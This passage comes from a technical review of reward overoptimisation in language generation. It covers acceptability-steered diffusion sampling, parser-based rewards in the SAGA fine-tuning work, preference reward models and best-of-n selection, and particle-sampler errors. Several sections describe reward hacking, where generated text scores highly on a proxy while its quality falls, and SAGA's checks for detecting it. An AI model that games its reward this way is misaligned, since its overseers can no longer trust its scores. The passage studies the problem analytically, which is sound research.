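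The table can't show whether the text got worse, because it reports only the score that the samplers were raising. It doesn't include perplexity, a measure of variety, a held-out classifier or human ratings. Most results with 16 or more particles are above GPT-2 Medium's 87.6. If acceptability measured quality, this would mean that selection alone had made a very weak model better than a moderately good one.

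Best-of-n's score stays roughly flat from 16 to 64 drafts, but the sampler still has to choose among several passing drafts with nearly equal scores. If this choice favours short, bland sentences, the effect would grow between n = 16 and n = 64, even though the percentage of passing texts has no room left to rise. On GSM8K, the same paper could check the answers against a key, so it had a measure independent of its reward.

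The scores also depend heavily on the implementation. Particle steering with four particles scored 69.8 in the original experiment and 48.4 in this rerun, and its ranking relative to best-of-n was reversed. In longer passages, using more particles sometimes lowered the score, which suggests a problem with the sampler as well as the reward. Comparisons within one of these papers are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

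Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement*. Their own implementation of particle Gibbs gave results so different from the published ones that they left it out of their MDLM comparison.

Lee and colleagues' method, IterRef, revises a text while the model is still writing it. At chosen steps, it blanks out some of the tokens again and has the model refill them. It then accepts or rejects the revision by QAlign's rule, applied to the provisional reward, again with λ = 10. It can repeat this many times before generation continues. Lee and colleagues report that on MDLM, IterRef with twice the compute of an ordinary run had a higher acceptability score than any competing sampler with 32 times the compute. Like Dang and her co-authors, they measured nothing else about the texts in these runs.

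One of the tests bears on what the score rewards. It applied the same amount of computation either at a single point during generation or evenly throughout.

| Reward | After 10% of the steps | After 50% | After 90% | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acceptability | 23.3 | 48.6 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| positive sentiment | 30.5 | 32.1 | 37.6 | 97.0 |
| toxicity | 7.0 | 16.3 | 37.6 | 65.0 |
| perplexity (lower is better) | 68.9 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 18.4 |

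Acceptability was the only reward for which revising near the end worked at least as well as revising throughout. By then most of the words are in place, so the program can mostly make local repairs. A nearly finished text with an incoherent plan can apparently score 87 after such repairs. Improving the other three rewards, including perplexity, requires changes from early on. This evidence is indirect because Lee and colleagues did not measure coherence, but it fits a score that depends on the form of sentences and very little on how they fit together.

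The results also depend on the base model. With LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, best-of-n raised acceptability more than IterRef did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to LLaDA's text being well formed to begin with, so corrections based on unstable, half-finished versions help less. In another LLaDA test, they split a fixed budget between rounds of revision and candidates per round. One round with 32 candidates scored 8.7, eight rounds with four candidates each scored 85.3, and 32 rounds with one candidate each scored 63.0. The 8.7 is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLaDA's text is well formed from the start. All three runs used the same classifier, so the differences come from the sampler.

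### What the selected texts look like

Without quality ratings, the only way to see what the high scores correspond to is to read the printed examples, which are few and may not be typical. Lee and colleagues print six texts steered by acceptability, three from each model, and two of them contain words that do not exist. An MDLM text about a journalists' federation uses "cofficial" twice, to describe reporting and stories, and a LLaDA text about a painting mentions a "stucceos" ceiling. A careful reader would object to both words, but CoLA leaves out invented words, so the classifier has had little chance to learn that they are errors.

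Another MDLM text is closer to the bland kind of failure. It continues "Once upon a time" with an announcement about a video game website, including two promises of "in-depth" coverage, and ends with an advertisement for more pictures "on my pictures page, just on the blog". Most of its sentences are grammatical, but the text has almost no content and is unrelated to the fairy-tale opening.

The LLaDA continuation of "The lake" is the most fluent of the six and reads like an encyclopedia entry. It places the lake in the basin of the Alapaha River and has that river draining into the Ocmulgee and then the Savannah. The Alapaha actually flows into the Suwannee, and the Ocmulgee is part of the Altamaha river system. The continuation also includes a precise-looking reference to the United States Geological Survey. Steering may not have caused these errors, since language models often invent facts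 without it, but the acceptability score doesn't reward correct geography.

Dang and colleagues print one continuation per sampler for each of three prompts. These come from runs with a sentiment reward, and they show the same gap between score and text quality. Particle steering produced a restaurant review that calls the chicken wings tender, then adds, "I also enjoyed keeping the wings in the refrigerator." The sentence is positive and grammatical, so a reward combining sentiment and acceptability would not have removed it either. Particle Gibbs produced a description of a lake with "plenty of holes in the middle" that recommends it for mountaineering. Best-of-n did worst on the lake prompt, with fragments about blood, black skin and ice that aren't even obviously positive.

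These examples show some improvement from best-of-n to the two particle methods, whose sentences are mostly complete but still have faults, mainly in meaning. One would expect such faults to remain after a sampler has removed most of the garbled text. However, nine texts are far too few to establish a pattern, and the sentiment classifier would also have influenced the results.

### A parser as the reward, in fine-tuning

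*SAGA* studies fine-tuning rather than sampling, but it is relevant because its reward is also mainly about grammar and it reports an independent check and ratings by native speakers. It uses a dependency parser instead of a classifier. The parser works out which word in a sentence depends on which. Such parsers exist for Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, which have little human preference data.

For each prompt, the base model writes 8 continuations in Danish, or 16 in Icelandic and Norwegian. The program selects the one with the highest reward, which is best-of-n sampling, and pairs it with a much lower-scoring one. If the difference in reward is large enough, the pair becomes training data for direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-scoring text more probable relative to the other. The trained model can then write new continuations for another pass.

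The Danish reward for a continuation with at least one valid sentence is

R = 0.5 + 0.5 (0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m).

Here c is the share of sentences that parse validly, which requires, among other things, a verb at the root, a subject and at least five tokens. d measures how deeply the sentences are nested, and m measures how varied the words are within a moving window of 20 tokens. A continuation with no valid sentence receives −1. Very simple sentences and repetition are two easy ways to get valid parses, and the reward protects against both.

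To detect reward hacking, *SAGA* compares the reward parser with Stanza, a parser with different training data. The gap between them is the share of sentences that the reward parser accepts, minus a Stanza score that combines valid parses with nesting depth. As a rule of thumb, a gap above 0.20 counts as hacking. So does a sharp loss of word variety or a high rate of repeated four-word sequences. The two quantities measure different things, so a gap above zero doesn't by itself indicate a problem. For Icelandic, the gap is 0.465 before any training because that version of Stanza learned from historical texts, so the researchers use a different rule.

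In Danish, four passes raised the share of continuations with at least one valid sentence from 69.0% to 96.9%, according to the reward parser. Stanza's figure had already risen from 86% to 99% after two passes. The gap after four passes was 0.10.

The researchers also repeated the four-pass training without the diversity term. The model's reward-parser score was similar, at 98.5 compared with 99.5 for the full reward with the same random seed, but the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.22. Its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia sentences rose from 19.8 to 32.5, so it had become worse at predicting normal Danish. *SAGA* concludes that the model had learned to fool the parser. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The gap is only just over the limit and was measured on 200 prompts. Removing the filter on training pairs instead raised perplexity just as much, to 32.7, with a gap of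 only 0.09. A third variant, without the bonus for a full parse, had the widest gap of the three, at 0.27, but the lowest perplexity, at 12.2. A wide gap and high perplexity therefore don't identify the same models.

A different Danish run used the parser alone as its reward. Its parse success fell from 69.0 to 61.0, and its word variety also fell. Because it did badly even on the parser's own measure, the run is better described as failed training than as a case of a high score without quality.

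The Icelandic results are closer to the usual pattern of overoptimisation. One alternative method, which generates new text throughout training and scores it with a parser, raised success as measured by this reward parser from 70.4 to 82.7, while success as measured by Stanza fell from 75.8 to 71.8. But with 400 prompts, the difference between two such Stanza figures has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 4-point fall could be chance. A second pass of SAGA's own method lowered the Stanza figure from 80.3 to 72.0, which is harder to attribute to chance. The reward parser's figure also fell, from 88.7 to 85.4, so tracking the reward could have revealed the overtraining.

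Native speakers compared continuations from the base model and the fine-tuned one without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the fine-tuned model in 69% of the Danish judgements and 80% of the Icelandic ones. Length does not seem to explain the preference, since it persisted when the fine-tuned model's text was no longer than the base model's. Norwegian speakers were almost evenly divided, at 52%, but they rated a different model from the one in the main results. In each language the raters saw fewer than 50 pairs of texts, and the Danish raters agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

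Raters marked grammar and fluency separately on a five-point scale. Danish raters gave the fine-tuned model 0.70 more for grammar and 0.50 more for fluency. Icelandic raters gave it 0.51 more for fluency but only 0.01 more for grammar, even though its success with the reward parser, which was supposed to measure grammar, had risen by 18 points. A reward can evidently improve text without measuring what its designers intended, at least when it includes a term for variety and the program discards doubtful training pairs.

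The native speakers compared only the base model and the version the researchers recommend. They saw no text from the runs that the 0.20 limit flagged, so it is unknown whether readers would have found that text worse.

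## Does a reward trained on overall quality avoid the problem?

Grammaticality is a narrow reward, so one natural response to the steering experiments is to choose a better score. A network could learn from readers' judgements of the whole text, including whether it is true and to the point. Developers of chat models do this with preference reward models, and translation researchers do it with quality metrics. These broader scores detect many faults that an acceptability score misses, but samplers can still over-optimize them, and the resulting faults are often harder to spot.

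### A score learned from comparisons

Developers show people two texts written for the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They train a network to give each text a number r, so that 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) matches the probability that people prefer text a to text b. A text whose r is higher by 1 should therefore be preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose r is higher by 3 about 95% of the time. Unlike an acceptability score, r has no maximum, so a strange text can in principle receive a very high score.

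Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers judged how well a summary would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. To test what the resulting reward models had learned, the researchers built pairs of texts in which one should be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a reward model scored that text higher, for models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

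| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a summary | the same summary with the people's roles swapped | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| the post's first three sentences | the same sentences shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| the post's title | another title from the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| the post's title | the same title written twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
| a human summary | the same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |

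An acceptability classifier would be little help with swapped roles, because "She left me" and "I left her" are equally grammatical. The reward models nearly always got these pairs right, but they were less reliable about the order of sentences. A broader reward should correct repetition, yet the larger model did little better than guessing between a title and the same title written twice, and worse than the smaller model. Adding the question in the last row usually raised the smaller model's score, even though the question was out of place in posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice.

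The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When somebody improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Human votes can also mix different qualities. Seven labellers compared two summaries of a post about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of the writer's worries but misstated one of them, while the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four of the seven chose the inaccurate one. A reward trained on such votes has to weigh accuracy against coverage, much as GRUEN's fixed penalties weigh grammar against repetition.

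### Choosing among 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 drafts from a 1.3-billion-parameter summariser, and labellers judged the winners. In separate runs, they selected the winners using one of three preference rewards or ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Quality peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with any of the preference rewards, and at a much lower level. Summaries selected by ROUGE also seemed to get worse much faster as n grew past the peak.

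This is the most direct evidence that a broader score helps a sampler, because the base model stayed the same and people judged the output. However, ROUGE differs from a grammaticality score. It rewards particular wording, so it can penalise a good summary that uses different words, whereas an acceptability score doesn't depend on what a summary is about.

ROUGE is weak partly because it stops being informative as the text improves. On pairs of summaries from a model trained only to imitate human ones, ROUGE matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model that Stiennon and colleagues had fine-tuned on human preferences, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The preference rewards still matched labellers' choices on 62% of those pairs, a figure that is low partly because labellers often disagree with one another about such close pairs.

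The clearest fall in human ratings comes from fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward, optimising each further than the last. Labellers liked the output more at first, then less, and eventually the reward's predictions ran opposite to their preferences. One of these models had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, which best-of-n would need about e^251 drafts to match. That alone doesn't make best-of-n safe, because KL divergences aren't comparable between the two methods. At the same average reward, labellers found the output of both about equally good, although the fine-tuned model had the larger KL divergence. The reward level is therefore a better guide than KL divergence to when a sampler may have the same problem.

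With moderate optimisation pressure, labellers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by the people who wrote the posts about 65% of the time, even after adjusting for length. Without the adjustment, the figure was about five points higher.

### Replacing human judges with a larger model

Human ratings are too expensive to trace a whole curve for many different rewards, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. To test a proxy, they sampled n answers, picked the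 one it scored highest, and recorded that answer's gold score.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the position of the maximum, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

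For best-of-n, this means a slow decline, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose the peak for some proxy lies at n = 64, or 3.17 nats. By the formula, 17% of the peak gain would be lost at n = 1,540, and all of it only near n = 870,000. If the formula holds, a practitioner who overshoots the peak moderately should lose some of the gain but seldom all of it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000. When they tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, it predicted the gold scores well. They do not derive the formula, and it cannot hold indefinitely if the true reward is bounded, because its predictions fall without limit.

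Larger proxies did better. β shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew, which makes the gold score peak higher and at a larger KL divergence, as long as α does not shrink too. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it. Answers from a 6-billion-parameter base model gained less from selection than those from a 1.2-billion-parameter one, presumably because they were better to start with, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

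Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Independent noise in the proxy slows the gain and so affects α, while most of β comes from unusual texts for which the proxy's training data are a poor guide. An example is a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

One riddle in the paper shows that the gold reward is only a stand-in. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the sampler used a small proxy with 12 million parameters.

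| n | Answer selected | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddle about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

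The correct answer is selected at n = 10 but not at any larger n. From n = 30 onwards, the selected answers are complete, fluent sentences, so an acceptability score would probably not have penalized them much. But the gold reward also rates the pothole answer above the sponge answer, and anyone who trusted it would conclude that n = 30,000 gave the best answer. Single questions do not follow the average curve, and this one was probably harder than most, but the example shows that a rising gold reward does not prove that quality is rising.

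The gold and proxy rewards also came from the same family of language models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with a common origin share mistakes, and the gold reward can't reveal mistakes it shares with the proxy. True quality may therefore peak earlier, and at a lower level, than the gold reward does.

### How much data a reward needs

These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, and reward models have since grown. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The base model, a small chat model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, which allows best-of-n up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

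They wanted to know how the best achievable gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Their theory combines two limits. One comes from the KL divergence K and holds even for a perfect reward. For any quantity f and any two distributions q and p, the average of f under q is at most KL(q‖p) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under p. Let f be t times a text's quality above the base average, where t is any positive number. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the inequality becomes

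gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). At n = 64, the gain is therefore at most 2.5 standard deviations, and a perfect reward would achieve about 2.3.

The other limit is the number of comparisons. In the simplified model, comparisons give no information about texts outside them. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, and only a fraction p of those suit a given prompt. The gain therefore cannot exceed roughly that of picking the best of 2pM texts, which is about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Together, the two limits imply that K should grow in step with log(pM). Since K is about log n for best-of-n, the useful number of drafts grows with the number of relevant comparisons. Real reward models do generalise to unseen texts, so p is better read as a rough measure of how far the comparisons carry over to new prompts.

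In the experiments, the peak gold reward rose roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. The growth is slow, but its exact shape is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 0.990. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the square root of its logarithm rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. A team that hopes to escape overoptimisation by collecting more comparisons should therefore expect each further improvement to require many times more comparisons than the last. The "peak" here is the highest point up to n = 8,192, which for a good proxy could be the end of the range instead of a turning point.

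The theory also suggests why quality falls. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each text by its expected quality given the comparisons. For any way of selecting texts with this proxy, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward, so raising one raises the other and overoptimisation cannot occur. An ideal proxy would give a text unlike anything in its data a score close to the average, because the data would provide no reason to score it much higher or lower. Trained networks, however, can give such a text a very high score. On this account, overoptimisation comes less from having little data than from giving texts higher scores than the data support.

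### Recent curves that rise and fall

Khalaf and colleagues found overoptimisation with much smaller proxies. Their gold reward was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and their proxies had 44 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues. They trained the proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with noise in a quarter of the labels, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold reward rose with n and then fell. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was no selection. Their smoother curves come from another experiment, in which they defined the true reward so that it declined among the highest-scoring answers. Those curves test their method for finding the peak and do not measure how often real rewards fail.

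Mathematics and reasoning problems don't need a gold reward, because a program can check the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base and a reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that collected human ratings of chatbot replies. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers from the paper's baseline runs of ordinary best-of-n.

| Problems | Best result at any n | Result at n = 512 |
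|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

These falls are large for a modest n, and the fall on the reasoning tasks is nearly total. *From Curiosity to Caution* also tested two small 2025 Skywork reward models on GSM8K. Both showed the same rise and fall, and neither did as well as the older OpenAssistant model. More recent training data had not solved the problem, at least for models with about a billion parameters.

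In one printed example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer at or near the top of a thousand. The question says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and asks for the difference between Raymond and David. The answer works through the problem in numbered steps and correctly finds that David does 100 pounds. It then calculates Raymond's load as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's, and gets a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. For another question, about rodents in a pet shop, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

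Format may explain part of the decline. The prompt told the base model to put its final number after a particular marker. The printed laundry answer omitted the marker, though its reasoning was also bad. If the checking program requires the marker, it can count an answer as wrong even when the reasoning is sound, and a reward model trained on general conversation is unlikely to favor answers that include the marker. That would still be a failure of the reward, since following instructions is part of quality, but a milder one than preferring bad reasoning.

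None of these experiments used a very large reward model as the proxy. The 70-billion-parameter model in the study by Aouad and colleagues only provided the labels, so the study did not test what weaknesses that model has when text is selected by its score.

### Translation metrics

Translation systems face the same choice among drafts, and researchers have trained networks on human ratings to predict how good a translation is. Many of these metrics work by comparing a translation with a reference translation written by a person. A system that translates a new document has no such reference. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* gets around this by using the system's own drafts as substitutes. If y₁ to y_k are drafts and u(h, y) is the metric's score for translation h with y as the reference, the method returns the draft h with the highest average

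(1/k) Σ_j u(h, y_j).

Suppose the metric compares three drafts and gives 0.9 for the first and second, 0.8 for the first and third, and 0.5 for the second and third, whichever draft serves as the reference. Leaving out each draft's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65, so the method returns the first draft, which agrees best with the others. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) combines this procedure with neural metrics to select translations for their estimated quality, whereas the usual search looks for the most probable translation.

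*Reranking by quality estimation* is simpler. A quality estimator predicts how a person would rate a translation, using only the translation and the original sentence. The system keeps the translation with the highest predicted rating, which is best-of-n with the predicted rating as the reward.

Translations selected by a metric tend to contain the errors it penalizes too lightly. Suppose a quality estimator subtracts 0.10 for an awkward phrase and 0.02 for a wrong number. If one draft correctly gives a train's departure time as 17:15 in stiff English, and another gives it as 17:50 in smooth English, the estimator scores the wrong one higher. With more drafts to choose from, at least one is more likely to be smooth, so an awkward but accurate translation is selected less often. If most of the smooth drafts have the right time, the selected translation will usually be right too, and the damage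 will be small.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding has some protection that reranking lacks, because it averages each draft's metric scores against the other drafts as references. An unusual translation that the metric happens to overrate resembles few of the other drafts, so its average should be low unless the metric rates it highly against almost any reference. The method doesn't penalize an error that most of the drafts share, since it rewards agreement with the other drafts.

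### Later failure or different failure?

Whether a broader reward does better depends on how strongly the sampler favors high scores. In the earlier example with four invented kinds of text, the acceptability score ranked bland text highest. Suppose a broader score between 0 and 1 matches the true quality of good, bland and ungrammatical text (0.9, 0.4 and 0.5), but wrongly gives 0.95 to the rare fourth kind, whose true quality is 0.1. The base probabilities stay the same, and the table shows the mean quality of the tilted distribution under each score.

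| λ | Acceptability score | Broader score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The broader score gives its best result, about 0.73, near λ = 8, while the acceptability score gives its best, about 0.64, near λ = 3.5. By λ = 50 the broader score has lost its advantage, and at λ = 100 it does much worse. Under strong selection, the result depends only on the highest-scoring text, which is dull for the acceptability score and nearly worthless for the broader one. With different figures, either score could do better under strong selection, so a reward that covers more qualities does not guarantee a better result at every strength.

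Human ratings of best-of-n summaries show that quality can peak higher, and at a larger n, under a preference reward than under ROUGE. They don't establish the same advantage over an acceptability score, because no one has located a peak for that score. Accuracy on GSM8K had fallen by n = 512, but this doesn't show that preference rewards fail sooner, because the base model, the task and the measure of quality all differed.

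There is better evidence that the failures differ in kind. The texts that Lee and colleagues printed after steering by acceptability include invented words and an advertisement instead of a fairy tale, which a reader notices at once. The laundry answer looks like a careful solution, and a reader who does not redo the arithmetic may well accept it. Perplexity and counts of repeated words would probably miss the error too. So a preference reward may produce fewer bad texts at a given strength but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

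A preference reward must also suit the text the generator produces. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model learned from a small amount of data on a fairly narrow range of summaries, nearly all of them readable. MDLM's mostly garbled text is nothing like those summaries, and a reward trained to choose between two decent summaries might rank it erratically. A grammaticality score could therefore be the better guide for a generator this weak.

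## Is the reward at fault, or the sampler?

Steering can produce bad text for two reasons. The tilted distribution p* may favour bad text, so that even a perfect sampler would return it, or p* may be mostly fine but the sampler may not draw from it accurately. The objective J from the first section separates the two, because a sampler with output distribution q falls short of the maximum of J by KL(q‖p*)/λ. This shortfall is the sampler's error, and it does not depend on whether readers would like text from p*.

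If p* is at fault, the engineer has to change the reward or lower λ, because extra particles only bring the output closer to the wrong distribution. If the sampler is at fault, more particles or a better algorithm should help, and a new classifier may change little.

The published acceptability scores suggest large sampler errors. Singhal and colleagues found that 28.9% of unsteered MDLM texts passed the classifier. Suppose that passing texts score about 0.9 and failing ones about 0.2. At λ = 10, the tilt would then multiply the odds of a passing text by exp(7), or about 1,100, so 99.8% of texts in the target distribution p* would pass. Particle steering with four particles reached only 69.8%, and only 48.4% when Dang and colleagues reran it. Most of the failing texts therefore come from sampler error and are weak evidence of what the reward favours.

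### Returning the best particle

Singhal and colleagues finish by returning only the highest-scoring particle, which maximises the score instead of sampling from p*. This step can do harm even if all the earlier steps are exact.

In the worked example with four invented kinds of text, a single exact draw from the tilted distribution at λ = 3 has a mean quality of 0.64, compared with 0.59 for the unsteered model. If the sampler instead makes four exact draws with the same reward and λ and returns the one with the highest score, the result is a bland text 64% of the time, and mean quality falls to 0.45.

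The remedy is to return one of the finished particles at random. Dang and colleagues do this with probability proportional to exp(λ r(x)), but their printed algorithm appears to count the reward twice, first in the rounds of resampling and again in the final choice. With many particles, the output would approach a tilted distribution of strength 2λ. Choosing among the particles with equal probability would avoid this. The released program may differ from the printed version.

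### Scoring half-finished text

Particle steering relies on provisional rewards for text that is still partly blank. The ideal provisional reward for an unfinished text x_t is

r(x_t) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | x_t],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might finish it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain why this is the right quantity. If a sampler knew it exactly and used it to choose every next step, all the finished particles would have the same weight and would follow p* without any correction.

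The formula assigns a high value to a small chance of success. Suppose an unfinished text has a one-in-ten chance of ending with a score of 1 and otherwise ends with 0. Its average final score is 0.1, but at λ = 10 its ideal provisional reward is 0.77, because later rounds of resampling can discard the failures. If a program estimates this reward from four random completions, there is a 66% chance that all four score 0 and the estimate is therefore 0. With 16 completions, that chance falls to 19%.

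Using more completions does not remove all the error, because the completions can still contain mismatches like "New Francisco", which were not in the CoLA classifier's training data.

With enough particles, errors in the provisional rewards would not matter because those rewards cancel out, but with few particles, a low provisional reward can permanently eliminate a good draft.

Singhal and colleagues plotted how closely provisional rewards track final ones for human preferences between images and for the toxicity of SSD-LM text, but not for acceptability. They also trained a separate network to predict toxicity from unfinished text. With eight particles, using this network raised the share of toxic SSD-LM texts from 25.0% to 39.0%, or from 29.7% to 38.0% as judged by the held-out classifier. The reward for finished text was the same, so the improvement came from better guidance during sampling.

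The best evidence on acceptability comes from Dang and colleagues, who filled the blanks with highly probable tokens instead of random draws. This change alone raised particle steering's score from 48.4 to 66.6 with four particles, and from 76.2 to 94.8 with 16. Provisional rewards were evidently a major source of error in the original version.

### Many particles, one ancestor

Repeated resampling can leave a population with little variety. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how unevenly the weights are spread. If w₁ to w_k are the weights after division by their sum, then

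ESS = 1 / (w₁² + … + w_k²).

The effective sample size (ESS) of k particles ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to k, when all the weights are equal. The four particles in the first section had weights of 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.14. Divided by their sum, these are 0.56, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.03, which gives an ESS of 2.5. If one particle's provisional reward instead rises by 0.5 while the others stay the same, the weights are 148, 1, 1 and 1, and the ESS is 1.04. The next round would then be almost entirely copies of one text.

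Variety disappears even when the weights are equal, because drawing with replacement omits some particles by chance. With four equally weighted particles, all the survivors descend from one ancestor after about six rounds on average. Singhal and colleagues resampled 50 times, and standard MDLM never changes a token once it has filled a blank, so the four finished texts would typically share about 44 of their 50 tokens. Unequal weights would make them even more alike. Choosing the best of four such texts is very different from choosing the best of four independent drafts. The problem is much milder with 64 equally weighted particles, which would take about 126 rounds to reach a common ancestor.

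The loss of variety may partly explain why remasking, which lets a model rewrite earlier tokens, helped so much. In Dang and colleagues' four-particle runs, remasking alone raised the score from 48.4 to 87.4. Remasking lets copies of one ancestor diverge again, but it also lets the model correct its mistakes.

A high ESS at the end of a run does not rule out this kind of collapse. Four copies of the same text have equal weights, so their ESS is 4. Dang and colleagues report an average ESS of 60.2 out of 64 after one iteration, but they calculate it only from the final weights. Ruling out collapse would also require a count of distinct ancestors.

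*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) addresses the source of the problem, which is that the base model proposes each next step without regard to the reward. For each particle, the program generates several candidate next steps, scores them all, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and uses their average weight to evaluate the particle. A second version, called fully adapted, evaluates the particles before resampling, so that copies of a promising particle can take different next steps.

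Tests of the method on MDLM used toxicity and perplexity as rewards, not acceptability. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled toxic, with eight candidates per particle and four completions for each provisional reward.

| Sampler | Steering classifier, 4 particles | Held-out, 4 particles | Steering classifier, 8 particles | Held-out, 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
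| particle steering | 25 | 19 | 57 | 48 |
| nested | 39 | 31 | 70 | 56 |
| nested, fully adapted | 40 | 39 | 68 | 60 |

The held-out figures rise too, so the improvement is not confined to the steering classifier. However, Yadala Chanchu and colleagues matched the samplers by calls to the diffusion model, and the nested versions call the toxicity classifier much more often, which gives them more opportunities to exploit its errors.

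They also found that the nested sequential Monte Carlo algorithm in a 2025 tutorial by Uehara and colleagues used the wrong weights. It weighted particles by how promising they looked at each step instead of by how much their prospects had improved, so the terms no longer cancelled and the bias remained however many particles the sampler used. With eight particles, four candidates and four completions, this version made 3% of texts toxic, compared with 70% for the corrected one, and an engineer who saw only the 3% might well have blamed the classifier.

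### Scoring only part of the text

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compute the toxicity reward on a fixed number of tokens at the end of the text. If s is the scored part and u the rest, the tilted distribution becomes

p*(s, u) = [p(s) exp(λ r(s)) / Z] × p(u | s).

The last factor comes from the base model. Given the scored part, even an exact sampler draws the rest from the base model's conditional distribution, however large λ is. An acceptability score for the last 50 tokens of a 300-token passage would not directly affect the first 250. This fault is in the reward, though it looks like an implementation detail, so using more particles cannot correct it.

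Lengthening the scored window covers more of the text but makes sampling harder. When the window grew from 50 to 300 tokens, with eight particles, the share of texts that the steering classifier labelled toxic fell from 57% to 29% under ordinary particle steering and from 68% to 47% under the fully adapted version. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues attribute this to toxicity being rarer and harder to predict over long passages, which makes the provisional rewards less reliable. They did not measure the text outside the window separately, so we don't know how much its quality differed.

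### What gradient samplers got wrong

Older work on left-to-right models shows how easily a sampler's error can be mistaken for a loss of quality caused by control. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) examined three methods that use gradients to revise a whole text in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*. Each method defines an energy U(x), which is low when the language model gives the text a high probability and the classifier gives it a high score, and aims to sample texts with probability proportional to exp(−U(x)). The gradient of U indicates which small changes would lower the energy.

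Gradients require continuous quantities, whereas text consists of separate words. Language models represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, and most points in this space correspond to no word. The three methods dealt with this differently, and none was guaranteed to reach its target:

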